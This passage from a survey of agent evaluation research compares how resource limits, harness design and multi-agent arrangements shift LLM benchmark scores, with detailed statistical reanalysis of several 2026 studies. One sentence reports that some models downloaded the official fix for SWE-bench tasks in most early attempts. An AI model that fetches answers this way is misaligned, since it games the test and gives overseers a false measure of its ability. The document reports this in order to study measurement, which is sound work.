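A container that reaches its processor limit slows down but keeps running, so the main danger is that the agent runs out of time. In the same measurements, average processor use was below 14% of one core, which suggests that memory is usually the tighter constraint. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment does not separate the effects of memory and processor limits.

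### When more memory changes the task

Fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain above 3×. Between 3× and no cap, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

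In bn-fit-modify, a task that involves fitting a statistical model, the effect of a memory limit depends on the LLM's approach. Some LLMs start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other LLMs write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

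For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the choice between 1× and 3× is mostly arbitrary, since it changes how often attempts crash but has no clear effect on the score. Removing the cap does change the tasks, because it makes additional solutions possible. The 3× boundary is specific to this benchmark.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic varied only the memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. If outcomes varied as much between attempts as they did for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the standard error of this difference would be about one point. The score rose with each increase in memory, which suggests the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

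Terminal-Bench has since changed its resource settings. The notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list eight of the 89 tasks as having too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Version 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with ample resources, then looking for a reasonable setting that leaves the scores unchanged. Any change to an agent's resources now counts as a new major version, and earlier results need to be rerun.

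Benchmarks also differ in how they handle memory limits. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, excludes attempts interrupted by outside failures but scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), the prompt tells agents that they have 8 GB of memory, but the container does not enforce the limit. An agent that plans around the stated limit may avoid a solution that would have worked.

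Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from a benchmark. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. An agent that solved 70% of those 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

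## Experiments that change the harness around the same model

Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score comes from its harness and how much from its model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did. Both papers' experiments used tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

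To isolate the harness's effect, a controlled experiment runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. The gaps between leaderboard entries don't isolate it, because each submitter chooses a different harness and tunes it differently.

### Three harnesses on research questions

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that can require searching the web, reading files and running code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

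The first harness, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, the same model plays three roles: a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that can send the answer back. In the third, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh context.

A software defect ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the second and third harnesses. Anthropic's service had begun returning an error code that its own programming library did not recognise. The table excludes these attempts and shows the percentage of the remaining Level 2 attempts that succeeded.

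| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus in ReAct and Opus with a rater. The defect ended 43 of the 258 attempts that Opus made with a rater. The gap would be 14 points if all 43 counted as failures and 31 if they had all succeeded, so the true gap is between those two figures.

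Even that range doesn't isolate the effect of organising the work differently, because ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct measures the differences in both organisation and tools.

The other two harnesses had identical tools, so tools can't explain any difference between their scores. For Opus, they differ by about 1 point, which suggests that much of the 28-point gap may come from the tools. The version with a rater scored 26 points higher with Haiku but 11 points lower with Gemini. With 86 questions, the standard error of these differences is at most 6 or 7 points, so the effect on Haiku is clear but the one on Gemini is uncertain.

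On Level 2, the gap between the best and worst harness was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. This contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

### An experiment in which the harness dominates

Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses and ran three models in each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness keeps the whole history in the context, passes raw error messages to the model and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarises older steps, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary failures. The full one also has the model check its work after each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. They ran each combination twice, and the table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

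| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Each variance is the average squared distance of three scores from their mean. GLM-5.1 averages 58.17, so its variance across harnesses is

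((−5.67)² + (−1.67)² + 7.33²) / 3 = 29.56

The bottom row averages 18.48 and the last column averages 2.37. The ratio is 7.80, so by this measure the harness mattered almost eight times as much as the model.

Both averages also include the interaction between model and harness, meaning the extent to which a harness helps some models more than others. The nine scores can be split into three separate parts:

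```
total variance   = model + harness + interaction
19.04            = 0.56  + 16.67   + 1.81

harness variance = harness + interaction = 18.48
model variance   = model   + interaction =  2.37
```

The harness alone therefore accounts for 88% of the variance between the nine average scores, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often two models swapped rank when the harness changed. Across three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, this happened in six of nine comparisons. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 in the minimal harness and lost to it in the full one.

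The six reversals are weak evidence that the harnesses suit different models. Six is the highest count possible, because any two models can swap places between at most two of the three pairs of harnesses. But if the models were equally good and chance decided each ranking, the expected count would be 4.5. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

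### Does the experiment support the general claim?

The models differed little partly because Zhang and colleagues chose three with similar scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). They restrict their claim to models of comparable ability, and the ratio depends heavily on that restriction. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness would raise the model variance from 2.4 to about 77 and lower the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.2, with the harnesses unchanged.

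The harnesses ranged from one with most safeguards missing to one with all of them. The full version scored about 10 points higher on average than the minimal one, which shows that the safeguards help but not how much two finished products differ.

All three harnesses allowed only 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per reply, which may also have lowered the models' scores. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved about 67% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. That is more than any model solved in the full harness, although the two experiments used different selections of tasks.

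Random variation adds about the same amount to both variances, which pulls their ratio towards 1, so it does not explain why the ratio is so large. But the repeated runs are surprisingly similar, with no pair more than one point apart. Liu and Han found that two runs of one model with the same setup disagreed on 6% to 8% of tasks, even on a set without the hardest ones. At 7% disagreement, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about 2.6 points, and the chance that all nine pairs would fall within one point is less than one in a thousand. Either these agents were unusually consistent or each agent's two runs were not fully independent, so the runs may understate the uncertainty.

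### An experiment in which the model dominates

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They corrected the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, keeping 642 tasks, and ran three open models once on every task in each of three existing harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
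| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

In this analysis, the task accounts for 31.7% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65% comes from chance and from some agents being better suited to particular tasks. These two sources can't be separated because each agent attempted each task only once.

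These percentages aren't comparable with the 88% from the other experiment. Zhang and colleagues compared average scores, while Dan and colleagues divided by the variance of single outcomes, which is far larger because a single attempt either succeeds or fails. The next table uses the published scores to put both experiments on the same scales. Its first three rows are in squared percentage points.

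| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the model | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Variance due to the harness | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| Variance due to the interaction | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Ratio of harness to model variance, each including the interaction | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Harness share of the variance in single outcomes | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The experiments still disagree about whether the harness or the model matters more. Even in the experiment where the harness matters more, it accounts for less than 1% of the variance in single outcomes, so a share of 0.3% doesn't mean that the choice of harness is unimportant.

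Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. If each of these 84 tasks were equally likely to favour either harness, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. For GLM-5.3, the corresponding numbers were 11 and 12, which is consistent with the two harnesses being equally good.

### Comparing a new harness with a repeated run

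Liu and Han ran seven models in three production harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many runs without changing anything. They cut off internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The agents edited about the same files after switching the harness as after repeating a run.

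Four of the models also ran on the rest of the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved in the first run, out of 391 tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 445 for the others.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5 | 79.3 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9 | 93.4 |

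Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code has many more features.

The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, whose success rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode. The likely cause is how the harnesses handled replies that reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, which ended 34 attempts, 33 of them failures. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, but the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.076).

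DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, averaged over two runs. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart, so OpenCode was not worse in general.

The repeats also prevented a false conclusion. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. A team that had made only the second run would probably have reported a harness effect, but averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

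### Similar scores at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026) also found small differences in success between harnesses in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. With the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the 8-point gap approached statistical significance.

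Token use varied far more. Including failed attempts, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

That ratio is probably too high. Goose's figure implies about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or about 750 per turn, which is very little for an agent that resends its history every turn. Vats and Golev used the totals that the harnesses reported, and they mention that differences in how the harnesses count tokens may have contributed. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens on another set of tasks and found 249,000 per task in Goose and 331,000 in OpenCode, a ratio of only 1.3.

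Liu and Han calculated costs from token counts and list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs differed by less than 10%.

A harness that adds less text to each request can still use more tokens overall. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps per task there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

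### Different routes to the same score

Two harnesses can also have the same average score but succeed on different tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the published code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks both in OpenCode and in CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark. The outcomes in the two harnesses differed on 12 of those tasks.

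Nadgir and colleagues conclude that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. The 12 tasks with different outcomes are only weak evidence for this, because two runs in the same harness would also have differed on some tasks. The model also had extended reasoning on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent.

Records of the agents' actions show that Opus 4.5 read its answer from an image of a chart in 62% of CORE-Agent runs but only 3% of Claude Code runs, where it usually took the number from the program's text output. Reading a chart succeeded 93% of the time after the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

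The agents also differed in how they dealt with broken code. Codex fixed the specific fault 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent did so 49% of the time. These direct fixes led to a correct answer in 95% of cases, compared with 68% when an agent rewrote the program from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests that it wasn't just due to agents rewriting programs on harder tasks.

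These habits may help explain the largest difference in the experiment. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so it was not a poor harness for every model.

### When the better model depends on the harness

A harness that helps one model and hinders another can change which model looks better. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows the results for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

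| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each task counted once, so the standard error of each lead is up to about 9 points. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could therefore be chance, but GPT's lead in Pi and the 38-point change between the two harnesses are too large to be chance. The evidence that these harnesses suit different models is much stronger than the evidence that Claude is better in OpenHands.

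Li and colleagues traced many failures to what the harness did after an error. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole attempt, as happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT usually set its own time limits, which may be one reason it did well there.

OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. Of the 55 runs that ended this way, 48 involved Kimi K3 sending an edit command without the text to insert. In a task about repairing a payments system, Kimi finished its design but then made this mistake four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design succeeded in Pi and openJiuwen. The rule saves money when an agent is stuck, but it can also end an attempt that needed only a clearer error message.

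Models did not reliably perform best in their own developer's harness. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks but not on Terminal-Bench 4, and GPT never did best in Codex.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse model rankings. However, Starace cites a much broader comparison, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which covers 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. It found that changing the harness made exact scores harder to predict, but the order of the agents remained stable.

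The two findings are compatible if the models in the broader comparison differ more in ability. A harness effect of 10 points can reverse the ranking of two models that are 5 points apart, but not two that are 30 points apart. Rankings may therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but not the leaders from each other.

Safety tests may be less sensitive to the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which Starace also cites, compared six leading models in four configurations. The harness had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. Some apparent harness effects may therefore come from how the test is presented, just as the answer format can affect results on multiple-choice tests.

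### Why the results differ so much

The studies disagree partly because the harnesses they compared differ in quality. Liu and Han, like Dan and colleagues, compared finished products, whose developers had already fixed many common faults. Comparisons that include a very basic or badly connected harness produce larger gaps. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that reflects the connection more than the harness's design.

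A good harness can make a large difference to a weak model. Wang and Huang (*Mingbird*, 2026) tested their own harness, designed for small models on a home computer, against three others on 18 tasks, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Mingbird | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.821 | 0.271 |
| 4 billion | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| 12 billion | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| 35 billion | 0.941 | 0.896 |

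With the smallest model, the harnesses other than Mingbird mostly failed because the agent stopped early. Of their 54 attempts, 53 ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and doesn't let the agent finish if any are missing.

Wang and Huang wrote both the Mingbird harness and the tasks, so the tasks may favour Mingbird. In a more convincing test, they switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks and changed nothing else. Over three attempts at each of 18 new tasks, this lowered the smallest model's average score from 0.861 to 0.710. An instruction to check the work, added to the prompt for every harness, did not close the gap.

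The choice of models matters for the same reason. In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, running each combination once. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). This supports the prediction that Starace's results contradicted, so the prediction may hold only for some tasks and harnesses.

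The results for Qwen3.8-27B also show that a single comparison may generalise poorly. OpenCode was the model's best harness in Harness-Bench but its worst on the larger set of repair tasks in Liu and Han's experiment.

The measured effect of a harness also depends on how much room for improvement the benchmark leaves. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, so no other harness could have raised its score by more than 2.5 points. On that benchmark's 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points, compared with 7.5 on the full benchmark. But harder tasks don't always produce a large gap, since GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of the same 51 tasks in every harness.

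Finally, many experiments are too small to distinguish a modest harness effect from none. If two runs disagree on a share d of N tasks, and neither harness is better, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(d/N). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it must be about 2.8 times as large as that. With d = 0.13, the share that Liu and Han found on hard tasks, the smallest reliably detectable differences are:

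| Number of tasks, one attempt each | Detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 445 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 2 |

The 8-point gap that Vats and Golev measured on 50 tasks could be real or due to chance. Small experiments can also exaggerate the spread between harnesses, especially when they compare many. If seven equally good harnesses are each scored with a standard error of 1.5 points, their highest and lowest scores will differ by about 4 points on average.

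Yao and colleagues tested whether the differences they found could help in choosing a harness. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score by less than 0.2 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

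## Experiments with several interacting agents

In a multi-agent system, changing one prompt can affect agents that never received it, and their reactions can make the effect larger or smaller.

### Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two players who cooperate throughout score three times as much as two who defect throughout.

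The players all had the same persona, a strategic participant who tries to maximise long-term payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph, 23.0% with the list and about 97% with the table.

Each model also played against four fixed programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Ye and colleagues measured how much a new persona format changed the model's cooperation rate against each program, regardless of direction, and averaged the four results. For GPT-5.2, changing the persona from a paragraph to a list had an average effect of 0.271 against the programs and 0.752 between two copies of the model. The table shows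 these effects in percentage points.

| Model | Paragraph to list, fixed programs | Paragraph to list, two LLMs | Paragraph to table, fixed programs | Paragraph to table, two LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With the list, interaction amplified the effect for three models and reduced it for DeepSeek. The influence of interaction also varied within a single model. The table changed GPT-5.2's play against the fixed programs more than the list did, but it made almost no difference when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Results against a fixed opponent therefore can't simply be scaled up to predict what two agents will do together.

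### How a pair can lock in

With the list, GPT-5.2's average cooperation rate of 23% probably combines a few pairs that cooperated almost throughout with many that hardly cooperated at all, which may explain why the effect can be so large. The published cooperation rates and payoffs imply that one player cooperated while the other defected in only 5% to 9% of rounds, compared with the 35% expected if both players had cooperated independently 23% of the time. Cooperation also varied widely between pairs. The reported margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 35 points, close to the 42 points that would result if every pair either always cooperated or never did.

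A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose that each player cooperates in the first round with probability q, and that a single defection in that round makes both players defect from then on. Over ten rounds, the expected cooperation rate is

q² + q(1 − q)/10

With q = 0.99 this gives 98%, and with q = 0.45 it gives 23%. A 54-point difference in the first move becomes a 75-point difference over the whole game. These values of q are chosen to fit the results, so the match doesn't prove that the agents behaved this way.

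When q changes by a small amount d for both players, the model's main term, q², changes by about 2q × d. The pair therefore amplifies the change if q is above one half and dampens it if q is below one half. If q changes for only one player, the term changes by q × d, which is never larger than d. In the games between two LLMs, both players received the new persona format, so part of the amplification may come from changing two agents instead of one.

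Lock-in can also hide a difference in behavior. A persona might make a model exploit a program that always cooperates, but two agents with that persona could still settle into mutual cooperation. This would explain why the table had such different effects on GPT-5.2 in the two settings, and it may also explain the DeepSeek result. The change in payoffs after the switch to a list corresponds to about 3% of rounds changing from mutual cooperation to one-sided defection, with no increase in mutual defection. This is expected if DeepSeek's pairs cooperated nearly all the time with either format.

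The prompts also differed between the two settings. Models playing against a program were told that their opponent followed an unknown fixed policy, while those playing against another LLM were told that the other player was a model "with the same prompt framing". A model that expects its partner to reason as it does has an extra reason to cooperate. A cleaner experiment would keep the description of the other player constant and change the persona of only one of the two LLMs.

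### Are the three personas equivalent?

Ye and colleagues treat the three formats as the same persona, and the texts mostly support this. All three include the goal of maximising long-term payoff and the advice to look for exploitable patterns and adjust the strategy to gain an advantage. But the paragraph mentions competition only in a closing phrase, "while staying competitive", whereas the list gives it a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". The list also leaves out the opening statement that the model is a strategic participant. It could therefore seem slightly more combative.

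That difference can't explain the GPT-5.2 result, because the table repeats the list's four instructions word for word and adds only labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more often with the table than with the list, and Claude Haiku 4.5 63 points more often. These two gaps are the experiment's clearest evidence that format alone can change how a pair plays. Gemini cooperated almost equally often with the list and the table, about 36 points less than with the paragraph, so the change in wording may have mattered more than the layout.

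Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, but that version also changed the meaning by calling defection "exploiting" the other person. Presenting the history of the game differently changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

### A simulated social network

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion on AI regulation, saw recent posts from its neighbours, and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers wrote the agents' profiles either as a list or as prose and recorded which agents interacted.

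With GPT-5.2, the agents chose the same type of action under both profile formats in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs with the same format would agree. The averages over 30 pairs of runs are better evidence. Prose profiles raised the share of interactions between agents with different opinions by 5.15 percentage points and lowered assortativity by 0.194. Assortativity is 0 when agents interact with their own opinion group as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they interact only within it.

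The direction of the effect depended on the model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, prose profiles made interactions across opinion groups 7.35 points less common. Assortativity fell slightly for Gemini and did not change significantly for Claude or DeepSeek.

For comparison, the researchers also raised each agent's chance of being active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5. This increased assortativity for all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. For GPT-5.2, the format of the profiles therefore had almost three times as large an effect as the increase in activity.

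The experiment does not show that a small difference grew as it spread through the network, because Ye and colleagues calculated the network measures from the same reposts and replies that they used to measure individual choices. For GPT-5.2, the 5.1-point fall in the share of interactions within opinion groups and the 5.15-point rise across groups are measures of the same change. The agents also kept their opinions throughout, so the simulation can't show whether the format would have made them more polarised.

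### How a group settles on a convention

Interaction can also turn a weak preference into a rule that the whole group follows. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025). In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a word from a short list and received a reward if the words matched. Groups eventually agreed on one word without central coordination. Some groups settled on a word that a single agent was unlikely to choose, so testing the agents one at a time would not have predicted the outcome.

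A standard model of copying shows how chance and preference combine. Suppose that half of N agents use word A and half use word B. At each step, one agent's word replaces that of another agent picked at random, and users of A are r times as likely to be copied as users of B. The chance that A eventually takes over the whole group is

1 / (1 + r^(−N/2))

If neither word has an advantage (r = 1), each wins half the time. In this case, a word's chance of winning always equals its current share, so early luck matters a great deal. If A spreads by luck from 10 to 14 of 20 agents, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. Identical configurations can therefore end with different conventions.

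With a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), A wins 72% of the time in a group of 20 and more than 99% of the time in a group of 100. A larger group reduces the role of luck but amplifies the bias. The agents in the experiment followed more complicated rules, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

### Team structures

Developers who build a team of agents have to decide how its members work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with several kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work, checks the results and combines them. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task until they agree.

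All systems had the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
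| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Compared with a single agent, the results range from 80.8% better for centralised teams on Finance Agent to 70.0% worse for independent teams on PlanCraft.

The records of the agents' actions help explain the contrast. A company analysis divides into parts, such as news, official filings and operations, which several agents can research at the same time. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent must look up the recipe, then move the materials, then craft the item. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up part of the budget.

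Most of the gain on Finance Agent seems to come from searching in parallel rather than from communication. Independent teams, whose members never exchange messages, gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for centralised teams.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra computation coordination failures cause. They are a poor guide to how often a team fails. Across all benchmarks, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, a centralised team on 53.7%, and an independent team on 63.0%, which is 1.2 times as many as the single agent.

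The paper also concludes that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held for 94% of the model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, where the single agent solved 63% of tasks, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it solved only 34%. The statistical evidence that the benefit of extra agents depends on the single agent's score also weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. Whether the work can be divided seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

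Which model fills which role can also matter. On BrowseComp-Plus, a centralised team in which a weaker Claude model directed stronger ones scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. With 50 to 100 tasks per configuration, the standard error of this difference is about 7 to 10 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Mixed centralised teams of OpenAI or Google models did worse than teams of only strong models. In all three families, however, mixed teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than the other way round.

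### Speaking order in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested whether the speaking order affects the result. Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They spoke in turn for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. The experiments covered ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions, with all models run at temperature 0.

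| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answer prevails | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Correct final answers | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row covers questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when asked separately and the debate ended with one of those answers. These made up about 45% of all questions, so the 21-point gap corresponds to about 9% of all questions. Yet accuracy changed by only 2.3 points, so many of the changed answers must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. In either order, the debate was more accurate than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%.

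Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but the speaking order also determined how many opponents had answered before the strong model. When it spoke last, two copies of the weaker model had already answered, often in agreement. Putting the strong model in the middle would help to separate the effect of speaking early from that of facing a majority.

The strong model's persona also affected accuracy. When the strong model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while prompting it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Making the strong model less agreeable and the weak ones more agreeable increased the strong model's influence further but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker models sometimes contribute something useful, which is lost if the team always follows its best member.

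*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) also reports an advantage for the first speaker. The agent that opened a debate won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. But Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which later answers had more influence. The agents in that experiment wrote their answers independently, and the researchers changed only the order in which other agents read them. In a live debate, speaking first can also change what the other agents write.

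The effect of speaking order can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. In the early rounds, all three leaned further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

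### One model summarises, another decides

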